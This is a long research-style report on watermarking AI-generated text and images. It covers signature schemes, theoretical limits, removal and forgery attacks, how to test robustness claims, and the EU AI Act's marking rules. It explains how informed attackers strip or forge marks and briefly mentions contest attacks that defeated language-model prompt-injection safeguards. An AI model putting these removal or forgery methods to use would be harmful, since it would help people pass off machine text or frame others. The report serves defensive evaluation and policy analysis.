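Green-list watermarks use the same key to add the mark and to find it, so publishing the detector lets anyone forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this with a *digital signature*, which has two keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot produce new signatures with it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide such a signature in the text itself:

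1. The model writes an opening passage in the normal way.
2. The provider hashes this passage, which reduces it to a short string of bits, and signs the result with the private key.
3. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to the signature, and a second hash of the passage scrambles it so that it looks random.
4. The model writes the next words in blocks, one for each bit. It draws a block again until the block's hash equals the required bit, which takes about two tries on average.

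The detector hashes the opening passage and the blocks, recovers the signature and checks it with the public key. It needs neither the model nor any secret, so a patient can check a medical summary without sending it to the model provider, and a court doesn't have to rely on a provider that is party to the case.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forger who has the public key and many genuine texts cannot produce a text that passes without copying a long run of words from one of them, unless the forger can forge the underlying signature. Counting words in 30,000 answers, which was enough to forge SelfHash, would not help. The proof does not rule out copying a whole signed passage into a different article, because the signature on that passage is genuine.

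The mark is easy to remove, though. If someone replaces one word in the opening passage, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches. An attacker who has read the design only has to change one word in each signed passage, and can run the public detector to confirm that the mark is gone. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only when a long enough run of words stays exactly as the model wrote it, a property they call *weak robustness*. That run could be long. If the encoded signature had 400 bits and each bit needed a block of four tokens, one mark would take 1,600 tokens.

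In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) combine resistance to forgery with tolerance of edits. Their *robust signatures* remain valid for texts close to the one the provider signed, but nobody can forge one for a text far from everything the provider has signed. They build these signatures from ordinary signatures and a hash that preserves information about how similar two texts are. They measure distance by the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so the guarantee covers replaced words. But inserting one word near the beginning shifts every later word and can make a nearly identical text count as distant.

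The detector also identifies the original version of any text it flags. This could help against piggyback spoofing, because a reader could compare the two versions and see which words had changed.

### The distance between human and machine text

Researchers have also proved limits on what any detector can do. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) notes that Sadasivan and colleagues proved one for detecting machine text that has no watermark. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between how likely a machine and a person are to write something in the set.

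A detector flags some set of texts. If the distance is d, machine text falls in that set at most d more often than human text does, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + d

If the total variation distance d between human and machine text is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine text. The detector's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, can be at most ½ + d − d²/2, or 0.595 here. As models learn to write more like people, d shrinks and both limits fall.

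A watermark can avoid this limit because the key gives the detector information that the text alone does not contain. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, text marked with one particular key would still contain more of that key's green words than human writing does, and the distance between the two could be close to 1. The limit matters again if a paraphraser removes nearly all of the key's influence and writes like a person, because the remaining distance is then small and no detector, with or without the key, can reliably tell the text from human writing.

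### Wandering away from the watermark

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible, assuming the attacker can judge how good an answer is and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality.

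The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hide where an essay came from needs an essay that would get the same grade, not the same essay in other words. The attack works like this:

1. Start with the marked answer and judge its quality.
2. Change a small part at random, for example by blanking out a few words and letting a weaker model fill them in.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original answer. Otherwise discard it and try another change.
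4. Repeat until the text no longer depends on where it started.

Each accepted change is a step in a random walk through all the good answers to the question. If the walk can reach every good answer and does not move in fixed cycles, after enough steps the chance of being at any particular answer is almost the same whatever the starting point. Neither the judge nor the tool that makes the changes uses the watermark key, so the final text is almost independent of the key. The detector therefore flags the final text at about its false-positive rate, the rate at which it flags text written without the key.

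The theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − false-positive rate)/2. This is half the rate expected from the reasoning above because the theorem assumes only that the walk works among answers of at least median quality, and only about half of marked answers start there. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. If the walk also works among poorer answers, the rate approaches 90%. Keeping the scheme secret would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider uses.

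Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news articles by Llama-2-7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. When GPT-4 compared successfully attacked texts with the originals, it preferred the originals only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The weaker model that filled in the blanks could not have written articles this good by itself, since GPT-4 preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons with articles that the weaker model had written alone.

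Zhang and colleagues also expect better models to favour the attacker. If a question has a million good answers, an attacker could add arbitrary conditions until only one good answer meets them all. A model able to find that answer could not vary it to embed a watermark. Models in November 2023 could not handle the kind of conditions this would need, so the researchers offered it only as a thought experiment.

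*CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper about image watermarks, gives a short proof that an undetectable watermark with a low false-positive rate cannot be *perfectly robust*, meaning that no change which preserves quality affects the detector's result. Nobody without the keys can distinguish a picture marked with one key from a picture marked with another, so the two are equally good. Replacing the first with the second therefore preserves quality, and a perfectly robust detector for the first key would have to accept the replacement. But a detector with a low false-positive rate must reject a picture that was never marked with its key. The proof does not rule out robustness within a limit.

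### Do the assumptions hold?

The weakest part of Zhang and colleagues' argument is the number of steps. Standard theory limits it to roughly

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π × e))

where π is the probability of the least likely good answer at the end of the walk, e is the error the attacker will accept, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the walk forgets its starting point. The logarithm is manageable. Even with 2²⁰⁰ equally likely good answers, it is only about 139 before allowing for the error. But if g is very close to 1, the number of steps could be enormous, and nobody can calculate g, because that would require a table with a row for every possible answer.

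Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested indirectly whether a long series of edits removes all trace of the original text. They altered one of two answers to the same question in up to 1,000 steps, then asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If no trace remained, the model would have been right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the source in the rest.

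This result undermines a premise of the proof but does not show that the watermark survived. A story can keep its plot and characters after losing its excess of green words. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also measured removal directly on three watermarks. The random walks removed the mark 26% of the time on average, and the rate fell to 10.5% when people checked whether the text had kept its quality.

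The difference arose because automatic judges made mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgements of altered texts and compared them with the verdicts of several automatic judges. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false approvals. InternLM, the main judge in their attacks, scored 69.8, and people found that about a third of the changes it approved had made the text worse. Such errors add up over hundreds of steps. A better judge might raise the attacks' success rate.

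Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests, but their figures describe random walks, not the best attack available. In the *MarkSec* tests, ordinary rewriting by a language model, which doesn't depend on the theory's conditions, removed most of SynthID-Text's watermarks.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, accept the impossibility result but change its assumptions. Their attacker has the marked model but is uncertain what an ideal model would look like. The provider adds small random numbers to the *biases*, the values in the model's last layer that make each token more or less likely whatever the context. The provider keeps these numbers as the key. The paper assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original biases is the marked ones, and that the uncertainty in this guess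 is the same size as the random changes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, removing the mark then requires a change roughly 60 times as large as the one that added it, which would make the model much worse.

In the experiments, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. But the proof covers only attackers who alter the biases, not those who leave the model unchanged and have another model rewrite its text. The proof's assumption also fails if the developer has already released the unmarked original.

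## How should a robustness claim be tested before it is published?

Proofs cover only changes up to a certain size, so developers have to test how a watermark holds up against larger ones. The most detailed advice on such testing comes from research on image classifiers. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of mistakes that had made weak defences look strong. They warned that a useless defence could pass every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. Most of the advice also applies to watermarks, as long as testers account for the secret key, the false-positive rate and the need to keep attacked content useful.

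### A claim that someone could refute

A developer who writes only that a watermark "is robust to paraphrasing" can dismiss any successful attack by objecting that it changed the text too much or needed too much access. Carlini and colleagues want a claim precise enough that an experiment could prove it wrong. For a watermark, this means stating:

- whether the attacker wants to remove the mark, forge it or both
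- what the attacker knows, normally the whole method but not the key
- how much marked content the attacker can collect, and how often they can query the detector
- how much money and computing time they can spend
- how good the attacked content has to be, and who judges it
- the detector's false-positive rate, and the kind and length of content
- the highest success rate at which the developer would still call the watermark robust

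Suppose a team has designed a text watermark called Lantern and is considering an attacker who knows the method but not the key, has 10,000 marked answers and $500 for computing, and cannot query the detector. The team might claim that this attacker will remove the mark from at most 20% of 400-token passages and get at most 5% of forged passages accepted. The false-positive rate is 1%, and an attack counts only if human readers rate the result at least 4 out of 5. Anyone who removes the mark from half the passages within those limits has refuted the claim.

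Carlini and colleagues say developers can keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and people who query the system can't work it out. A watermark key is usually easy to replace, but attackers can learn some green lists by counting words in marked text, so developers have to test whether the key stays secret. The learned parameters of a neural image detector are much harder to replace, because developers would have to train a new encoder and detector and keep the old detector running for pictures already in circulation.

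The attacker's computing budget is harder to settle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should not limit it artificially, and that a defence has no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in 24 hours. But a watermark's provider may only need to make removal cost more than it is worth to a student or a spammer. A test with a fixed budget is reasonable if the budget is well above that amount. A limit of $5 would be suspicious, since researchers have spent under $10 to train paraphrasers that remove most text watermarks.

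Researchers also have to state whether their claim covers attackers who can query the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) defines two levels of removal attacker for image watermarks. Both can add noise they choose to a watermarked image, and the stronger one can also submit batches of images to the detector. The paper names the attacker that each scheme withstands, so readers can see that an earlier design is secure only against the weaker one. Guo and colleagues consider two attackers for their text watermark, neither of whom gets feedback from the detector, so their results would not apply to a provider that offers a public checking tool.

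The false-positive rate has to cover every way the verifier might accept a picture, as *Made to Measure* requires. For example, a detector that checks a picture at eight rotations to undo any tilting has eight chances of a false match, as it would if it tried eight keys.

### Attacking the design

The team should start with a fixed attack set, because it takes little effort to run and may refute the claim immediately. For images, the 34 attacks in *WARP* are a reasonable minimum. *WARP* measures detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. To confirm a rate that low, a team would need about 30,000 unmarked pictures with none flagged, by the 3/n rule.

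Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, advise researchers to treat earlier attacks as a sanity check and put the results in an appendix, because for any known attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. In the main evaluation, researchers should look for the weakest part of the new design and attack it. They also found that the best attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and that it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails.

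The team can go through the documentation and work out what each design choice reveals to an attacker. If the encoder adds nearly the same pattern to every picture, the team should try averaging many marked pictures to estimate that pattern. If the detector relies on sentence boundaries, the team should move them. *WARP* suggests attacking a scheme without a key by simply running the marking tool a second time.

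A watermarking scheme can resist one kind of forgery but not another. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) distinguishes two ways to forge a mark in a finished picture. An attacker can steal or estimate the key, or copy the internal signal that the detector's neural network computes from a marked picture. The paper criticizes researchers for usually treating these as one security problem. A new key would stop someone who had stolen the old one, but someone who copies signals could copy from a newly marked picture. A team that shows only that attackers can't learn the key hasn't tested for copying.

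The attacks also have to account for anything the scheme chooses at random. ME-Net, a defence for classifiers, hides random parts of each picture and reconstructs the picture from what remains. Its designers' attack left the classifier with 35% accuracy on pictures altered to fool it. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 40 random choices at every step, accuracy fell to 15%. In a watermark the key is the random choice, so the team should develop its attacks on many surrogate keys unless it can show that one is enough.

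A test attack must also pursue the result that would count as success. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence with a separate detector for each category of picture. The designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool every detector, when it only had to fool the one for the category the classifier predicted. Tramèr and colleagues missed this at first, and when they corrected it, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For watermarks, Ye and colleagues ask testers to judge success by the provider's actual detection rule, including any check for suspiciously poor matches.

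Some attackers may target the system around the watermark instead of the watermark itself. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends testing every step from the picture to the verdict, including the registries and accounts. For example, if a watermark carries an account number, someone who can edit the provider's list of accounts can make the picture appear to come from another user without altering it.

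When a team fixes a weakness in its watermark, its earlier test results no longer apply, because the attacks were designed for the old version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, and compares the final attack to the test data that researchers hold back when they train a model. If a team keeps adjusting its watermark until a particular attack fails, that attack can no longer serve as a held-out test, and the team needs a new attack.

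### Checking that the attacks work

An attack can fail because the watermark is strong or because the attack has a bug. Tramèr and colleagues found such a bug in a published evaluation. The designers had tried a standard attack with two measures of progress, and it succeeded 8.5% of the time with one and 32% with the other. These measures normally give similar results, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the designers had left out a step of the attack. Their own attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without triggering the detector.

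Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the attacker's budget until the attack succeeds every time. With unlimited changes any attack should work, so one that still fails has been implemented or measured incorrectly. For the 200-token text with a fixed green list and a 1% false-positive rate, replacing 50 words at random escapes detection about 0.1% of the time. The rate rises to 28% at 100 words, 83% at 150, and 99% at all 200. It stops at 99% because the detector still flags 1% of texts that contain no watermark. If the rate levelled off at 60%, something would be wrong with the attack or with the code that counts successes.

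This check shows that the 0.1% result at 50 words reflects how hard it is to succeed with random replacement, not a programming error. It can't show that the attack is a good one, because random replacement passes it even though an attacker who has learned the list needs only 24 changes.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes another check. The tester plants altered pictures that are known to fool the classifier, then sees whether the attack can find them. The paper estimates that this would have exposed eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. A watermark team could do something similar by giving the attack the real key. An attack that learns green lists should then succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, its failures without the key are not evidence that the watermark is robust. This check might have explained why one forgery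 attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in the *MarkSec* tests but over 90% of the time when another group ran it.

Borrowed attack code also needs checking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a faulty attack can invalidate any robustness result that depends on it. The paper describes AttackBench, which compares implementations of attacks on classifiers and ranks them by how well they expose a model's weaknesses.

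To decide when to stop strengthening an attack, the team can double the effort and see whether the results change. Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps in one of their attacks and restarted it ten times, and accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. A watermark team could double the number of marked answers, or the number of rewrites it tries for each passage. If the success rate is still rising, the test has not yet measured the attack's full strength.

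### Scoring the results

The team should record which attacks succeeded on each passage or picture. It should then report the share of items on which at least one attack succeeded and the share on which the single most successful attack did. It should report these figures separately for removal and forgery.

Percentages can mislead if readers don't know what they are percentages of. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 passages marked with SynthID-Text from each of two collections, and counted how many escaped detection and also passed a quality check:

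| | Web text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged before the attack | 192 | 113 |
| No longer flagged after rewriting | 178 | 112 |
| No longer flagged and good enough | 170 | 104 |
| Successes as a share of all passages | 85% | 52% |
| Successes as a share of flagged passages | 89% | 92% |

The detector had missed 87 of the answer passages before anyone attacked, and the rewriting defeated the watermark in almost all the rest. Measuring the attack's success against all the passages therefore makes the watermark look much more robust in the answers than it was. Li and colleagues warn that a low success rate may mean that the detector found few marks before the attack, that the quality check was strict, or that measurements were missing. The team should report all the counts.

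If the attack software crashes on 8 of 100 passages and succeeds on 30, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 38%. Li and colleagues counted such software failures as unsuccessful attacks, while *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) counts them as successful. A developer making a robustness claim should follow the second practice, because the missing cases might have refuted the claim.

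Judging quality is the least reliable part of the test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several problems with using language models to judge attacks on other language models. The judges do worse than people, attackers can fool them, and a defence that works like the judge may score well without being effective. A paraphraser trained to score well with an automatic judge might learn to do so without keeping the text good. Li and colleagues screened their 26,096 outputs for empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable text and found 254 bad ones, including 20 that had counted as successful attacks.

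People should check at least a sample of the attacks that an automatic judge counts as successful. If the judge gives an attack a success rate of 80%, and readers reject 30% of a sample of 200 successes, the corrected rate is 56%. The team testing the claim also has to measure the false-positive rate on unmarked content that it did not use to set the detection threshold. Li and colleagues, for instance, describe their 1% false-positive rate as a target, not a measured rate.

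### Outsiders, code and test keys

People who have spent a year building a watermark tend to stop attacking it too early. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to try as hard as they can to show that their defence doesn't work. They also want other people to repeat the evaluation, even if the designers have followed all the advice.

Designers can make testing much easier by releasing their code and trained models. Carlini and colleagues ask for this because, they report, three researchers who tested defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released version should be the one the designers tested, and should come with a simple command that runs the whole defence on one input. A watermark needs two such commands, one to mark content with a given key and one to run the detector.

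The team can't release the keys that protect real customers' output, but it can create test instances, which are copies of the scheme with their own keys. It could publish the key for one copy so that outsiders can reproduce every figure and check that their attacks run properly. It could keep the key for another copy secret while outsiders attack that copy, and publish the key afterward. An independent person should hold the secret key and score the attempts, because the team has an interest in the result.

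Testing only the live service is a poor way to check a robustness claim. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce. Outsiders who test the live service should record the dates and model versions.

To refute a robustness claim, outsiders also have to attack the scheme within the claim's stated limits. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside those limits useful research but not a break, since the designers never promised to withstand it. For example, removing Lantern's mark with a stolen key wouldn't refute its claim.

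### Lantern's results

The figures in this example are invented. The Lantern team watermarks 1,000 passages of 400 tokens each, and the detector flags 960 of them. The removal rates below are shares of those 960. To test forgery, each attacker writes 500 new passages. Every result is for the strongest attack that the team or either of two outside groups found.

| Attacker | Marks removed | Forgeries accepted |
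|---|---|---|
| Generic: ordinary edits and paraphrasing, chosen without reading the design | 18% | 1% |
| Informed: knows the method, has 10,000 marked answers and $500 for computing | 58% | 3% |
| Detector-querying: the same, with 100 yes-or-no answers from the detector per passage | 79% | 14% |

Lantern's claim was at most 20% removal and 5% forgery. Both parts would have seemed true if the team had tested only the generic attacker. The informed attacker's removal rate was far above 20%. The forgery part narrowly holds. The detector accepted 15 of 500 forgeries, so the team can be 95% confident that this attack's true rate is below about 4.6%. A better attack might still exceed 5%.

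The team may then publish this claim: "The detector's false-positive rate was 1%. Testers knew Lantern's method but not its key, and had 10,000 marked answers and $500 for computing. Without access to the detector, no tester got more than 3% of forged 400-token passages accepted, but testers removed the mark from 58% of passages without spoiling them. With access to the detector, these rates rose to 14% for forgery and 79% for removal."

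The sentence is clumsy, but a provider could use it. It implies that a flag is fairly good evidence that the provider's model wrote the passage, as long as the detector stays private. If the detector doesn't flag a passage, that is very little evidence that the model didn't write it, since most people who know the method could have removed the mark.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Readers can often spot a weak evaluation without rerunning it. The following should make them doubt a claim of robustness:

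- All the attacks are generic edits, such as cropping or swapping in synonyms, that someone could have chosen without reading about the scheme.
- The paper reports an average score without a detection threshold. Suppose attacked pictures keep 75% of a 48-bit message on average, and the detector needs 34 matching bits. If every picture keeps 36 bits, the detector catches them all. If half keep all 48 and the rest are down to 24, which is what guessing gives, it catches only half.
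- The paper measures quality separately from success. If an attack removes 60% of the marks and 60% of its outputs are good enough, the share that meets both conditions could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.
- The "adaptive" attack comes from a paper about another scheme. Tramèr and colleagues often found designers reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one.
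- The attack's success rate does not rise when the attacker may change more, or the paper tests only one budget.
- The comparison uses the figures that rival designers first published, although later attacks have lowered them. Carlini and colleagues insist on the lower figure.

A poor evaluation doesn't prove that a watermark is weak, but it gives readers no reason yet to believe that the watermark is robust.

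### Skill, incentives and cost

The result of an adaptive test depends on who runs it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defence. They found that AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from parts of earlier ones and tunes them to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program fooled the classifier on between 3% and 51% more pictures than AutoAttack did, and on the others it did about as well. Such a program could raise the minimum standard of tests run by people with little experience. But it combines known techniques, so it would probably miss a weakness that nobody has exploited before, such as Tree-Ring's sensitivity to a sideways shift.

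Recruiting more people to attack a scheme helps test a robustness claim. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which over 500 participants attacked safeguards for language models. One safeguard, Spotlighting, uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. As few as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed set succeeded against it. An automated search tailored to the safeguard succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the contestants found 265 attacks that worked. A watermark contest can draw on the same range of ideas if contestants get the full design. The organisers should report how many people took part and for how long, because an unbroken watermark is weak evidence of robustness if only three people tried to break it.

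Authors gain little by breaking their own scheme, since a high robustness figure makes a paper easier to publish. Other researchers have little reason to break it either. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed a new one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading conferences that adaptive attacks later defeated. It doubts that outsiders will do the same for language models, where attacks are slower and computing costs more.

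Providers could pay for this work by offering a bounty, as software companies do for reports of security flaws. The terms are easy to write when a claim includes numbers. For example, Lantern's team could pay anyone who gets more than 5% of forgeries accepted within the stated limits. The bounty must be worth a skilled person's time, and winners must be free to publish after a fixed delay, unlike in the music industry's contest of 2000. Reviewers and conferences could also help by accepting papers that honestly report 58%, and by asking for an adaptive attack before they accept a paper that calls a watermark robust.

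Cost is a weaker excuse for limited testing of watermarks than of language-model safeguards. Training an autoencoder to remove an image watermark took less than an hour on one GPU. Human readers are more expensive. If three people each compare 1,000 rewritten passages with the originals, at three minutes per passage, the work takes 150 hours, or $3,000 at $20 an hour. Checking a sample of 200 would cost $600. A company that watermarks the output of millions of users can afford that, though a student may not be able to.

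### Publishing attacks without helping abusers

People can use a strong attack on a watermark to pass off machine-written text as their own or to frame someone else. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this problem through responsible disclosure, a common practice in computer security in which researchers tell the people affected first and publish after a reasonable delay. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had attacked and offered to share their code and altered pictures. Designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues also argued that the paper would help people who build defences much more than it would help attackers, partly because they knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen.

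That last argument doesn't hold for watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use. A delay also helps a watermark provider less than it helps a software company, which can usually send its customers a repaired version. A provider can change how it marks new text, but anyone who has an old text can still remove the old mark from it. The provider could counter forgery by no longer accepting the old key, but its detector would then stop recognising genuine old texts.

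The case for a delay therefore depends on the attack. Researchers who report that ordinary rewriting removes a mark tell abusers very little, because anyone with a chatbot can try it. A program that forges a deployed watermark is more dangerous, since it could produce false evidence against people who have no way to check it. Researchers could publish the success rates and a general description first, and share the forging program only with approved testers until the provider has had time to respond.

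Withholding an attack program prevents misuse only while the program is hard to rebuild. If a paraphraser costs less than $10 to train, someone who has read a clear description of it can make another. Researchers who attack a test instance of a watermark can usually publish everything, because its key protects nobody's text. Readers can then check the result, but an attack that works on any key will also work on the deployed watermark.

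## Do the rules that require watermarks require tests against an informed attacker?

The EU rules on marking AI output do not explicitly require tests against an attacker who knows the watermarking scheme. The European Commission's code of practice requires providers to assess their marks against deliberate attacks, but it lets them choose the attacks and does not specify how much the attacker knows. A provider that tries only general-purpose removal tools could probably satisfy the wording.

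### Article 50 and the Code

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article does not define *robust* or mention attackers.

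Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026). The EU's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). In Poland, the regulator has been able to inspect and fine companies since 28 October (Media News, *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści*, 2026). The same article summarises the Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 50, which exclude very short outputs and source code. Excluding code makes sense, since Nemecek and colleagues found that a SynthID-Text detector did barely better than chance on it.

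The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which became final in June 2026, turns the four adjectives into commitments. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations, including Google, had signed by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Companies that don't sign must show that their own approach satisfies Article 50, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) points out.

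The Code uses "will" for duties that the authorities monitor, and "encouraged" or "may" for measures that are optional for signatories. Much of its material on attackers is optional.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate attacks

Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to "typical processing operations", which the Code sorts into three groups:

- changes that leave everything in its place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots, swapped words, or letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet
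- changes that move things around, such as cropping, rotation, paraphrasing, or translating a text into another language and back
- copies made through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a page or filming a screen

The Code classes paraphrasing and back-translation as typical operations, although researchers treat them as removal attacks, and ordinary rewriting removed most of SynthID-Text's marks in the *MarkSec* tests. The day after the December deadline, Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) told Hungarian readers that slightly rewriting a text, or translating it into English and back, makes the hidden pattern practically disappear. Both methods are among the operations that the Code classes as typical. The article gives no measurements, and it may overstate the effect of slight rewriting, since textGrain still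 caught most passages after light editing.

Today's text watermarks therefore seem to comply only because the duty is limited to what is technically feasible. The Code sets no minimum detection rate and does not specify how heavily a tester must paraphrase, compress or crop. One provider could reword two sentences of a passage and another could rewrite all of it, and both could report that they had tested paraphrasing.

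The Code's robustness requirement applies to all of a provider's marking techniques together. Images normally need both signed metadata and a watermark, so one can make up for weaknesses in the other. Plain text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it has only the watermark. Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though, according to the Code, the mark may be less reliable than in very long texts.

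The Code's examples of deliberate attacks are copying, removal, regeneration and modification. Signatories have to choose "plausible real-world threats" that suit the content, the mark and the way people will share the output. Copying a mark onto other content is a kind of forgery, but the examples don't include forging a mark after learning a green list.

The measure opens by requiring solutions that maintain their intended performance under both ordinary alterations and attacks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), another law firm's summary, follows that sentence and lists watermark removal among the things a mark must withstand. The detailed paragraphs require less of marks under attack. Signatories must ensure that marks *are robust* to ordinary processing, but only that their robustness to attacks *is assessed*. A provider that found a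 paraphraser removing 97% of its marks would have done the assessment, but could still have broken the rule if a better mark was feasible.

The Code's instructions for measuring resistance to attack fit forgery better than removal. Signatories measure it by whether their detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. After a successful removal, the detector finds no mark to examine. Signatories must also report the same metrics as for unaltered content, such as the error rate, which the glossary describes as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. Taken literally, that covers false positives but not missed marks. The drafters probably meant both, because the Code also requires low error rates on the provider's own marked output.

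### Who tests, and who sees the results

Signatories have to test their marks before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. They do the testing themselves but "may" bring in independent experts, and the Code suggests this especially for *red teaming*, in which people play the attacker. They also have to document in general terms how they comply. A market surveillance authority can obtain that documentation, and access to the marking and detection systems, if it gives reasons.

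The public has no right to the results. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, had argued that companies that benefit from a presumption of compliance owe the public summaries of their testing and monitoring. It also wanted anyone to be able to request further documents, with an exception for trade secrets. The final Code contains neither requirement.

Article 50 refers to technical standards, but none yet specifies a test method. Until recognised methods and benchmarks emerge, signatories use internal benchmarks and industry best practice. The developers of Lantern, the invented watermark from the previous section, could report that generic attacks removed 18% of marks, explain why they consider those attacks plausible, and omit that informed attackers removed 58%.

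There is a good argument for reading the Code as requiring tests against an attacker who knows the watermarking scheme. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed how their text watermarks work, so such an attacker is clearly plausible, and adaptive attacks have been part of the state of the art in security research for years. An authority could insist on an informed test for these reasons, but it would have to make the argument itself because the Code does not.

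A recognised benchmark could help, because signatories could no longer choose only the attacks that suit them. But it would give designers a fixed list to prepare for, as StirMark did.

### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission published two drafts before the final version, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati dall'intelligenza* in December 2025 and *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in March 2026.

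| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes named | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Attacks named | Copying, removal, regeneration, modification, amortisation | The same five | The same, without amortisation |
| Attack success rate as a metric | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Rate limits on the detector | Required | Required | Encouraged |
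| Adaptive threat modelling | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts | Where appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The list of ordinary changes doubled while the duties concerning attackers shrank. Both drafts define an *amortisation attack* as one in which the attacker does a difficult job once and reuses the result to make many later attacks easy. The most effective informed attacks on text are of this kind. The attacker trains a paraphraser or learns the green lists once and can then attack any passage. Signatories can still test such attacks, but the document no longer names this category.

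The drafts of the Code defined *adaptive threat modelling* as continuously monitoring a system's security and adapting it where necessary. This means adapting the defence, though the term sounds like a requirement for adaptive attacks. *From "label your deepfakes" to a full content provenance and governance framework*, an account of the December draft by the Austrian law firm E+H, lists it next to regular testing under adversarial conditions. The drafts' examples of threats were recompression, conversion to another format and re-voicing recorded speech, none of which requires knowledge of the watermark. The drafts also required signatories to move "beyond generic robustness benchmarks" and define threats specific to each use, but the final Code has no equivalent sentence.

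No version of the code required a test by someone who knows the scheme. The March draft came closest, because a provider reporting an attack success rate has to name an attack and state how often it worked, and a reader could then ask why the provider chose that attack. In *Commission publishes second draft code practice marking and labelling AI generated content*, the Commission presented the March draft as a simplification that gave signatories more flexibility and a lighter compliance burden. The final text went further in the same direction.

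### Detectors for the public, and for attackers

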